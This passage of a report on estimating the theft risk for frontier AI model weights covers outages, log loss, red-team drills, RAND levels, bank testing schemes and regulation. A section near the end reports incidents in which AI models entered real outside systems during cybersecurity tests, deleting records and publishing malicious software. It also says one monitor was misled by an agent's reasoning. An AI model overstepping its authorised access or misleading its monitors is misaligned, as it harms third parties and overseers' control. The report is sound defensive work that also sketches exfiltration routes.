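0.5 × 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.7%

That is small next to the 4.2% a year for normal operation, but it comes from only a day and a half of degraded security in an average year. The same amount of time in normal operation carries a risk of about 0.017%, so each degraded day is roughly 40 times as risky as a normal one. This is because the intruder's chance of success is about four times the usual figure and is spread over three days instead of 30.

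The 9% estimate depends on the intruder being able to finish in three days. Sending the full 2 terabytes in that time requires a connection of about 62 megabits a second. If a physical limit of 1 megabit a second stayed in force during the outage, only 32 gigabytes could leave, and the intruder would have to compress the weights to less than a sixtieth of their size. The 9% would then be much too high, and most of the remaining risk would come from people carrying out disks. For this developer, keeping the limit in force during an outage is probably worth more than restoring the service a day sooner.

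The 15% chance that an intruder is in place is just as sensitive, because it depends on how long each foothold lasts. If each lasted 122 days, the median Mandiant found for espionage, that chance would be 49%, and accidental outages would add 2.2% a year.

### When the attacker causes the outage

An intruder who already has a foothold doesn't have to wait for an accident. Suppose that one foothold in ten is used by an attacker who also causes an outage, and that the chance of theft is again 9%. The added risk is:

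2 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 1.8% a year

This is more than twice the risk from all accidental outages, although the developer would suffer a deliberate outage only once every five years and an accidental one every two years. An intruder is present in 15% of accidental outages and in all deliberate ones, so the chance of theft per outage is 1.4% for accidental outages and 9% for deliberate ones.

The least supported number here is the assumption that attackers deliberately cause an outage from one foothold in ten. There is no public case of an attacker causing an outage to steal model weights. If the share were one in 100, deliberate outages would add about 0.2% a year to the risk of theft. At about one in 27, they would add as much risk as accidental outages.

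Good arguments support a low figure. An outage draws attention, and engineers looking for a fault may find an intruder. A restart can also remove malware and leave the weights encrypted. A spy making quiet progress has little reason to take these risks. But the figure could be higher because some intruders get stuck. If the weights sit on an isolated system, an emergency may be the only time somebody connects equipment to it, which is why RAND describes attackers who disrupt a service on purpose. An intruder who is about to lose access also has less to lose by attracting attention.

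### Why outages and attacks are not independent

Multiplying the frequency of outages by the chance of an intruder is valid only if the two are unrelated. Suppose an assessor counted all 0.7 outages a year, both accidental and deliberate, and applied the 15% to each. The estimate would be about 0.9% a year, but the true figure in this example is 2.5%.

When the power fails, the developer should put the chance that an intruder is inside at about 39% before investigating, rather than 15%, because two of every seven outages are deliberate. This is a reason to look for an intruder after every outage, including those with an obvious mechanical cause.

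Attackers can also exploit an outage they didn't cause. An intruder who could stay for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one accidental outage. Others might use weather forecasts to time an attack for when defenders are likely to be busy. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that on 29 December 2025 attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant while the country was struggling with snowstorms and low temperatures, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

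Sometimes an outage happens because staff discovered an intruder. Donnellan and colleagues report an increase in outages linked to information security, a category that includes disruptions staff cause while responding to an incident or installing a patch. A developer that shuts down its login service to expel an intruder weakens its controls while it knows the intruder is inside.

Sites don't fail independently either. Johnson and Ma estimate that when one reactor at a plant with several loses outside power, there is a 28% chance that all of them do. The estimate is 83% for faults in the wider grid, though it rests on only two events. Data centres can also drop off the grid together. Power Magazine reports that 60 in Northern Virginia did so in July 2024 after a single fault on a transmission line. Customers see no outage if the backup power works, but all 60 sites depend on their backups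 at the same moment. If the invented developer's sites share a grid, the developer shouldn't assume that one will be running normally while the other recovers.

### How hard it is to cause an outage

The difficulty of causing an outage by cyberattack depends on the outage's size. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption from the largest known cyberattack on a grid. GovAI finds that the difficulty lies in coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than in any single technical obstacle. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation probably restrains them outside a war.

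Smaller attacks look easier, and GovAI says this of a $10 billion attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes a scenario in which attackers from OC4, RAND's second-highest class, cut off power to about a million US customers. The attacker class is an assumption of the scenario, not a finding about who could succeed. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reports a senior US energy official's warning that expanding the grid to supply AI gives adversaries more to attack. The US has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

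Recent cyberattacks on power plants have reached physical equipment without cutting off many customers. Attacks in Poland disrupted communications but not electricity generation or heat supply (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). The attackers did stop a steam turbine at a second heat and power plant, but CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators' quick response with keeping heat and electricity flowing to customers. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) describes a small British plant that was offline for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. The attribution to Iran comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

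Physical sabotage has been more effective. In January 2026, a fire on a bridge carrying high-voltage cables in Berlin cut off power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses (Euronews, 2026). The local grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, called the fire an arson attack and said the power cut lasted around 100 hours (*Electricity is now restored for everyone*, 2026). Damage at one place was enough to cause an outage longer than the three degraded days in the worked example. Russian strikes on substations in Ukraine have also done far more damage to the grid than Russian hacking.

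Blacking out a district does not necessarily weaken a data centre's security, because backup generators should start and the security controls may keep their power. A thief could instead cut the site's fibre cables. Damaged cables were the leading cause of publicly reported IT outages in 2025. But unless the site has a backup line, the thief would also lose the connection needed to send the weights out.

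An intruder who already has a foothold would probably find it easiest to break something inside, for example by crashing the login service, corrupting a configuration file or setting off the fire suppression system. Staff cause many outages by accident, which suggests that causing one can be easy. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents crashed one of the company's shared software services. Many intruders who could never black out a city could therefore cause a local outage, and the one-in-ten estimate depends more on whether attackers want the attention an outage would bring than on whether they can cause one.

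### What missing logs do to the investigation

An outage can also destroy the evidence of a theft. Suppose that in normal operation, traffic logs would reveal 90% of bulk transfers. If a search of those logs finds nothing, the chance that an intruder who reached the systems holding the weights took the weights falls from 10.7% to 1.2%. If an outage wiped out half of the logs, the search would reveal only 45% of transfers.

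Of 1,000 such intruders, 107 would take the weights. Investigators would find evidence of about 48 of these thefts in the surviving logs and miss the other 59. They would find nothing in about 952 cases, including the 59 missed thefts, so the chance that the weights were stolen when a search finds nothing is 6.2%, five times the chance when the logs are complete.

The assumptions in this calculation favor the developer in two ways. First, they treat a theft as equally likely to happen while logs were being recorded or during the gap, but a thief would prefer the gap. If four in five thefts fell in the gap, the chance of theft after a clean search would be 8.9%. Second, the calculation starts from the 10.7% chance for normal operation. With the chances used above for degraded operation, an intruder who reaches the systems holding the weights takes them 22% of the time, and a clean search of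 half the logs lowers that only to about 13%.

Some of the loss may be permanent. Donnellan and colleagues describe a 2025 battery fire at a South Korean government facility that permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Logs kept in the same building as the servers could also be lost in a fire, so the developer should send copies to another site as it records them.

Records that survive an outage can still be deleted before investigators need them. CERT Polska (2026) reported that the investigation of the second Polish plant took more than three months and uncovered a previously unseen route into the plant's systems. If the invented developer deletes its logs after 90 days, the standard period that Mandiant describes, an investigation that long would outlast them. The developer should therefore suspend deletion as soon as an outage begins. It should also ask its network provider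 for any traffic counts the provider keeps. Even a rough daily total could show whether something the size of the weights had left over the network, although it would miss a heavily compressed copy or one carried out on a disk.

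## Testing the defences with red teams

A red team is a group of people or AI agents that a developer authorises to attack its systems and find their weaknesses before anyone else does. Nearly every probability in the worked example is a guess. A red team can replace some of these guesses with evidence, but it can't measure how many attackers will try next year.

### Five kinds of test

Tests differ in where the testers start and what they are trying to do, so they inform different parts of the estimate:

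| Test | What the testers do | Figure it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Check for known flaws | Look for outdated software, weak passwords and wrong settings | Part of the 0.5 chance of a foothold |
| Attack towards a set goal | Start outside and try to reach a target by any permitted route | The 1.1% chance that a whole attempt succeeds |
| Assumed foothold | Start with an ordinary employee's account | The 0.2 chance of reaching the weight-holding systems |
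| Dummy exfiltration | Start next to a fake weights file and try to get it out | The 0.2 chance of getting the weights out, and the 90% chance that the logs would show it |
| Simulated outage | Attack from a foothold while some controls are down | The 9% chance of theft in a degraded period |

Checking for known flaws is the cheapest test but the least informative about theft, because a clean result shows only that the system lacks the flaws on the tester's list. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing banks, points out that such checks often look at one system in isolation, whereas a real attack uses people, procedures and technology together.

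An attack from outside is the most realistic test, but it produces little evidence about the last layers of defence. At the invented developer, only ten of every 100 attempts reach the systems that hold the weights. To find out whether those systems would stop an intruder, the developer should let the testers start inside them.

The fake we

ights file in a dummy exfiltration test should sit in the same storage as the real weights, with the same permissions and monitoring. It can be filled with random numbers, which are safe to lose. But random numbers hardly compress, and a thief might compress real weights to a sixteenth of their size, so the developer should plant a 125-gigabyte file as well as a 2-terabyte one. The testers don't have to finish the transfer. If they can send 1 megabit a second and staff cut them off after six hours, they will have taken 2.7 gigabytes, or about 2% of the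 smaller file.

The fake can stay in place afterwards as a honeypot, a decoy that raises an alarm when anyone touches it. RAND includes honeypots in its SL3 measures but notes that many experts think they don't work.

### An outage drill, step by step

A drill should test the developer's behaviour as well as its equipment, because much of the danger in an outage comes from shortcuts that staff take to restore the service. The invented developer could run one like this:

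1. Choose one site and one realistic fault, such as losing the login service and the log collector together. Write down in advance how each control should behave.
2. Put the fake weights on that site's servers and withdraw the key to the real ones, so that a mistake can't expose them. The other site serves the customers.
3. Tell only a small control group about the drill. Agree who can stop it, and leave fire alarms and emergency exits alone.
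4. Give the red team a foothold a few days early, since the 9% figure assumes that the intruder is already inside when the outage begins.
5. Cause the fault. Observers note when each control stops, and whether it then blocks access or allows it.
6. Let staff repair the site as they normally would while the red team goes after the fake weights. Observers record every emergency account, bypassed filter and hurried copy.
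7. Keep going after the service returns, until every control is back at full strength. Trigger each alarm on purpose to check that it works.
8. Compare the red team's own record with the logs to see how much the logs missed.

The time between the fifth and seventh steps replaces the guess that security stays weak for three days. The last step gives a figure for how much investigators could learn from the logs after a real outage.

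The developer can't run enough drills to measure the 9% directly. If that figure counts as much as ten earlier cases, one drill in which the red team fails lowers it only to 8.2%. A drill in which the red team gets the fake weights out instead raises it from 9% to about 17%. That also raises the combined yearly risk from accidental and deliberate outages to about 4.8%, up from 2.5%.

Drills are much better at finding controls that fail open. A door that unlocks when its power fails will probably do so every time, so even one drill is worthwhile because it is enough to find the fault. A developer that considers a live drill too risky can start by talking through the outage, which may reveal a missing plan but won't reveal that the door unlocks.

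### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

RAND's testing requirements become much more demanding from one security level to the next, and each level includes those below it:

| Level | Main tests |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The developer's own security staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation tests the system before the developer considers it secure; staff face practice phishing attacks |
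| SL3 | Testing never stops, and covers buildings as well as networks; an elite outside team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Software and people try to get weights out; the outside team has a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services |
| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for zero-days and other serious flaws |

The automated test at SL4 is especially useful for outages. RAND suggests placing a program inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed. Because the program runs all the time, it would be running during a real power fault and could reveal a network filter that failed open for ten minutes overnight. In the manual version, testers start at the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways out.

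The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, which requires exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. The draft doesn't suggest a frequency. A developer could therefore comply by testing once every five years, though it would probably have replaced most of the system by the next test.

Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The developer would check that each sampled chip keeps its memory hidden from the host server, can prove what software it is running, and rejects unsigned code. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery were faulty, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty chip. But a hidden back door might leave all three features working, and a spy might need only one altered chip.

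### How financial regulators test banks

Financial regulators have run realistic attacks on banks for years. The Bank of England and two other UK regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Union's equivalent is TIBER-EU. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that EU law requires significant institutions to undergo such a test at least every three years, and that the European Central Bank has adopted TIBER-EU for this purpose.

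These tests are "intelligence-led", meaning they copy the attackers most likely to target the particular bank. In TIBER-EU, an outside company first studies who those attackers are and what they could find out about the bank. The bank then chooses at least three scenarios, and a red team attacks its live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the bank's defenders go through the attack together, step by step.

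If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and has to record it. The exercise then combines an attack from outside with a test from an assumed foothold. The record is important for an estimate because a team that needed help to get in, but then reached its target unaided, counts as a failure at the foothold and a success at the later steps.

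At least one TIBER-EU scenario has to involve a loss of service, but this isn't an outage drill. The ECB says that leg-ups, the help given to the red team during a test, shouldn't include disabling security controls, and an outage disables them. An AI developer that copied TIBER-EU would have to add the drill separately.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It doesn't give the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate, so it is more useful as a list of weaknesses. Some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets, had help desks that barely checked callers' identities, or didn't separate development systems from live ones. Some were also poor at detecting outgoing data. Even important, regulated financial institutions had these weaknesses, so an AI developer shouldn't assume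 that its logs would show 90% of bulk transfers until it has checked them against trial transfers.

Tests under TIBER-EU, the European framework for red-teaming financial firms, do not end in a pass or fail. Likewise, when an AI developer announces that outsiders have tested its security, the announcement should not be read as a pass. To use the result, an estimator needs to know where the testers started, what they were trying to reach, how long they had, how many attempts they made and what was off limits.

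### How to read a clean result

Suppose that ten independent tests of the last layers all fail to get the fake weights out. The developer might conclude that the layers work, but luck could explain the result. If each test really had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that the result rules out success rates above 26% at 95% confidence. With *n* clean tests, the limit is:

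1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean tests in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. A single success raises the limit considerably. With one success in ten tests, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 39%.

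The 26% is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and it ignores what the developer believed before the tests. The invented developer starts with a 10.7% estimate that an intruder would defeat the last layers, and gives that estimate as much weight as evidence from ten earlier intruders. Ten clean tests would halve it to about 5.4% and cut the yearly risk of theft in normal operation from 4.2% to 2.1%, assuming the testers are as good as real attackers. If the developer counts each test as only half a real intrusion, the estimate falls to 7.1% and the yearly risk to 2.8%.

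Tests that start outside the company are an impractical way to demonstrate a very low risk. To show that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed from start to finish, the developer would need 299 tests in which the red team fails every time. At 12 weeks each, one after another, these tests would take 69 years.

### Testing one layer at a time

Testing each layer separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If two layers each stop at least 90% of attackers, and they fail independently, at most 1% get through both. A developer can be 95% sure that one layer fails less than 10% of the time after 29 tests with no failures, so two layers take 58. The developer would be a little less sure that both limits hold. Being at least 95% sure of both takes 36 tests per layer, or 72 in all, about a quarter of the 299 needed to test the layers together.

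The saving depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from one administrator account that controls both layers. The layers then fail together about 5.3% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if they were independent. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases, because each measures only its own layer's 10% failure rate.

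RAND's rule for SL3 and above partly solves this problem. RAND asks for layers that should each stay secure even if all the others have completely failed, and requires each layer to be tested separately. If any layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed, even if the others would have stopped the attacker. The rule sets the number of these layers at two for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5.

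The developer should give the testers everything an attacker could gain by defeating the other layers. To test the outbound limit, for example, the red team would start with the administrator account. If the team can use it to raise the limit, one test has been enough to find the shared weakness, which testers who start with an ordinary account might never find.

### What a red team can't show

A red team's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If the team gets the fake weights out, anyone at least as capable could probably do the same. A failed attempt is some evidence about attackers who are no better than the team, but much weaker evidence about a top-priority state operation. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months, without the limits of time, money, ethics and law that bind testers. Leg-ups make up for some of the missing time, but they don't give a team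 a stock of zero-days.

Red-team tests can only partly cover insiders. Malicious insiders were among the attackers that CBEST tests most often simulated in 2025, and RAND wants red teams to have employee credentials. Such tests can show what a bribed employee could do, but not how many employees would accept a bribe, and few companies would want to test that by offering their staff real money. A network test that finds no weaknesses is therefore no reason to lower RAND's high score for bribery by top-priority state operations.

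Tests of physical tampering have similar limits. TIBER-EU allows testers to break into a building and plant a device if the bank formally consents and the law permits it. But a 12-week test of the developer's own premises won't reveal whether someone has altered a chip at the factory.

Results also go out of date, because a frontier developer may have added a data centre and hundreds of staff since the test. The estimate should give old tests less weight, particularly if the developer has since changed the layer that the testers attacked. If the developer has moved to a new cloud provider, an earlier clean result might be almost no evidence that the current defences work.

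### Cheaper tests with AI agents

AI agents may solve some of these problems by making tests much cheaper, as Cathedral's quick entry into Anthropic's business systems suggests. If each test takes an agent one day, a developer running ten at once can finish 299 in a month. It can also repeat the tests whenever it changes its network, which keeps the results up to date.

This is a strong argument for testing continuously, but 299 runs of one model are not independent tests, because they share the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defences contain a flaw which this model can't find but a state could. That chance is still 10% after 299 clean runs, and would be after another thousand. Using several different models helps, as does adding human testers who know what the models tend to miss. Human testers are also needed for physical security, since agents can't try the doors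 or carry out a disk.

The 1% limit from a large batch of clean runs therefore applies only to that model attacking that version of the system. It is enough for a routine check that nothing has broken since last week, but it is weak evidence about a top-priority state operation.

### When a test attacks the wrong target

Testing can itself cause a break-in. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests measured the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's own defences, but a developer that uses AI agents as a red team would face the same danger.

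Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the cause of the first three incidents the company found. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. In a later assessment, Anthropic attributed a fourth incident to the same kind of misconfiguration in a test by Irregular.

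| Model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's systems, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

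Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not detected anything. Anthropic found the first three incidents in late July, the earliest of which dated from April. A fourth, from January, came to light in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

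The first search also shows that a few hundred clean tests can't rule out rare break-ins. It covered 141,006 runs, six of which led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 299 runs would have a 98.7% chance of containing no break-ins. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so the rate depends heavily on which exercises the developer runs.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its view in September and now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It is most concerned about Mythos 5. In a simulation of the incident involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

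Correct settings would have prevented these four incidents, but they don't remove all the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

Some monitors might not catch such a model either. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. A developer shouldn't count that monitor as an independent layer, since the agent it monitors can mislead it.

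According to Anthropic's account of the first three incidents and its later assessment, none of the four put its weights at risk. It said the models in the first three ran on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and it found no sign in any of the four that a model had pursued goals beyond its task. A red team that tests the defences around weights has to work closer to them than those models did. If the invented developer ran 100 automated tests a year, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of letting the real weights out, testing would add about one percentage point to the yearly risk of theft. Using fake weights and withdrawing the real key should remove most of that added risk. The developer should also check every route to the internet before each test, tell the agents exactly which systems they may attack, and have someone watching who can cut the connection.

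## Combining the estimates and judging the result

To get a single figure for the year, the invented developer has to add up everything that could end in theft without counting any intruder twice. Three parts are ready to add, all of them illustrative:

| Part | Yearly rate of theft |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 3.9% |
| Outages that attackers cause | 1.8% |
| Accidental outages | 0.7% |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 6.3% |

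These figures are rates, meaning the average number of thefts a year. A year with two thefts counts twice towards the rate, so the rate is higher than the chance of at least one theft in a year. If thefts occur at random, a rate of 0.063 gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.063), or about 6.1%. The difference is small here, but a rate of one theft a year would give a 63% chance, not 100%.

The 4.2% chance for normal operation corresponds to a rate of about 4.3%, which covers the two footholds that attackers gain in the developer's systems in an average year. In one foothold out of ten, the attacker later causes an outage, and the 1.8% already includes those cases. Removing them lowers the rate by a tenth, to 3.9%. Without this correction, the combined chance would be 6.5%.

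Accidental outages need no such correction. An intruder who is inside when the power fails loses only a few days of normal operation, and those days would have added about 0.02 percentage points to the year's risk.

Outages contribute almost two-fifths of the total, although the developer's controls are weak for only about two days in an average year.

The 6.1% estimate is still incomplete because it mainly covers attackers who start outside and copy the weights from a running server. Insiders who already have permission to read the weights, stolen backups and unwiped disks each need their own rate. If those rates totaled 1% a year, the combined chance would be about 7.1%. Floods would add roughly 0.1 percentage points.

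### How far the answer depends on its inputs

The table changes one input at a time and shows the combined yearly chance that results:

| Input | Value used | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 4 | 1.6% (1 attempt) | 14.5% (10 attempts) |
| Chance of capturing the shared administrator account | 5% | 4.1% (0%) | 8.1% (10%) |
| Chance of theft from a foothold during an outage | 9% | 5.0% (4.5%) | 8.4% (18%) |
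| Share of footholds in which the attacker causes an outage | 1 in 10 | 5.0% (1 in 100) | 8.0% (1 in 4) |
| Length of a foothold | 30 days | 5.7% (10 days) | 7.5% (122 days) |
| Accidental outages a year | 0.5 | 5.8% (0.25) | 6.8% (1) |

The number of attempts, already the weakest input, matters most. Better measurement of accidental outages, which is comparatively easy, would barely change the answer.

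Changing inputs one at a time understates the uncertainty, because several could be wrong at once. The estimated risk of theft is about 19% with ten attempts a year and a 10% chance of capturing the shared account, but about 1% with one attempt and no shared account.

Uncertainty about the number of attempts matters less when the developer is choosing between defences. More attempts raise the risk under every option, so a defence that halves the risk at four attempts a year will roughly halve it at one or ten. The developer needs a good estimate of the number of attempts to decide how much to spend on security in total, but needs it much less when deciding what to buy first.

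### What a bandwidth limit is worth

Suppose the developer installs a hardware limit on outgoing data that no administrator account can lift, and this cuts the chance of getting the weights out from 20% to 2%. An attacker who captures the shared account can still read the weights, so the chance of passing that layer is 33.5% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3). Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.335 × 0.02, or about 0.07%, and the yearly chance in normal operation falls from 4.2% to about 0.3%.

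How much the combined figure falls depends on what the limit does in an outage:

| | Normal operation | Outages | Combined yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardware limit | 3.9% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Limit fails open in an outage | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Limit holds in an outage | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the limit fails open, outages account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. An assessor who looked only at normal operation would miss that share and would have no reason to test the limit with the power off.

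These figures also assume that attackers don't adapt to the limit. If the limit led them to bribe someone to smuggle out a drive, with a 15% chance of success at that step, the figure for normal operation would fall only to 2.0%. If the limit failed open and intruders found out, more of them might cause outages. If they did so at one foothold in four, the combined chance would rise back to 5.2%. The limit is still very worthwhile, provided that the developer also guards its disks and checks how the limit fails.

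### How to report the result

The inputs are far too uncertain to justify reporting 6.1% alone. In the earlier simulation for normal operation, plausible errors could make the result about four times too high or too low. Applying the same spread to the combined figure gives a range of roughly 1.6% to 22%. The average, about 8%, is a better single number than 6.1% for deciding how much to spend.

The report also has to give the period. The same estimate comes to 0.5% a month, 6.1% a year or 27% over five years, and a company that wanted to sound safe could truthfully quote the first. For the invented developer, a usable summary might read:

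In the 12 months from 5 December 2026, the chance that an outside attacker obtains a usable copy of the weights is about 6%, with a plausible range of 1.6–22%. The estimate covers criminals and foreign states, in normal operation and during outages. It excludes stolen backups, discarded disks and insiders who already have access. It depends most on the number of serious attempts (assumed to be four a year) and the administrator account that controls two layers of defence.

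The date matters because the estimate can go out of date overnight. The developer should decide in advance which events will force a new one:

- An intruder gains a foothold, even if staff expel them. If one reached the last layers before being stopped, the combined figure would rise from 6.1% to about 7.0%.
- An outage weakens a control, or a control fails in a way that nobody expected.
- The weights move to a new site or cloud provider, or someone finds a copy that was missing from the inventory.
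- A red team gets the fake weights out.
- A new model is much more valuable to steal than the last one.
- Outside news changes what attackers can do, such as a break in the encryption that protects the backups.

A developer could update its theft estimate on the same schedule that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets for reports on the most advanced models. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, explaining why its risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report and record what changed and why. Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update. Reports on a company's most capable models generally need an update at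 least every six months.

### Judging someone else's estimate

Most readers will see only a summary, but its wording often shows what has gone wrong. The last column gives the size of each error in the worked example:

| Fault | The sign that betrays it | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attacker | "Threat actors" or "sophisticated attackers", with no stated size, budget or level of access | Counting three attempts by criminals and leaving out one by a state turns 2.4% into 0.3% |
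| Independent layers assumed | A list of layers, or a product of their failure rates, with nothing on shared accounts, suppliers or power | 2.4% instead of 4.2% |
| Outages left out | Every control appears to be working as designed, with nothing on backup power or recovery | 4.2% instead of 6.1% |
| Silence read as safety | "No evidence of theft", with nothing on what the logs would have shown | After a clean search, the chance that an intruder near the weights took them could be 1.2% or 10.7% |
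| Test results stretched to state attackers | "Outside experts could not get in", with no starting point, time limit or number of attempts | Ten clean tests still allow a 26% success rate, and only for attackers no better than the testers |

The last four faults all make theft look less likely than it is. Failing to specify the attacker can skew the estimate in either direction. For example, a high estimate may apply only to the most capable states.

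Estimates can also be too high, and an assessor who checks only for optimism will miss this. One sign is that someone has combined a count of thousands of attempts with the chance of success of a planned operation. Another is that someone has added up near-miss scores to get the total.

Published security statements rarely pass the whole checklist. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports do well on the first item because they name the attackers that the company's protections don't cover. After finding the hidden recording device, OpenAI said it had "no indications" of stolen weights, a statement that has the fourth fault.

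There is particular reason to suspect the fourth fault in this industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts from government, industry and universities. They thought that many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which left them open to intrusions that nobody would notice. They also considered it unacceptable to rely on discovering a break-in afterwards, or hearing about it from someone else, when the asset has this much geopolitical importance. The meeting took place before the incidents of 2026, and the summary gives opinions rather than measurements, but it is a reason to ask any developer how it would know about an intrusion.

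### What developers' own frameworks promise

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It classes protection against theft of the weights under "containment measures".

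The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved scientific problems.

The weakest areas included risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining it, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer with a framework like that could estimate a 6% yearly chance of theft but have no way to tell whether that was too high.

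The scores measure written commitments, so a company could protect its weights better or worse than its document implies. Companies may also have revised their frameworks since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, so it is worth comparing versions instead of reading only the latest.

### What the rules require

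The EU Code and three US state laws now cover the protection of weights:

| | Protecting the weights | When a theft is reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Name the attackers, and put listed controls or equivalents in place | When it is part of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers the security of "unreleased model weights" | When it "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days |
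| New York, RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, with a yearly outside audit | The same | 72 hours |

The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It has the most detailed rules on weights. Each company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is very close to RAND's OC3. They must also include insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out. The Code doesn't mention states here, only "other expected threat actors", but a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers.

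Several of the Code's controls match steps in this method. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They must encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into memory that loses its data when the power goes out, so a blackout should leave no readable copy. They can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download.

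The Code's five-day reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of, or reasonably suspects, its model's involvement. The definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, as well as copying them. However, the deadline formally applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and that wording fits a stolen model poorly. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

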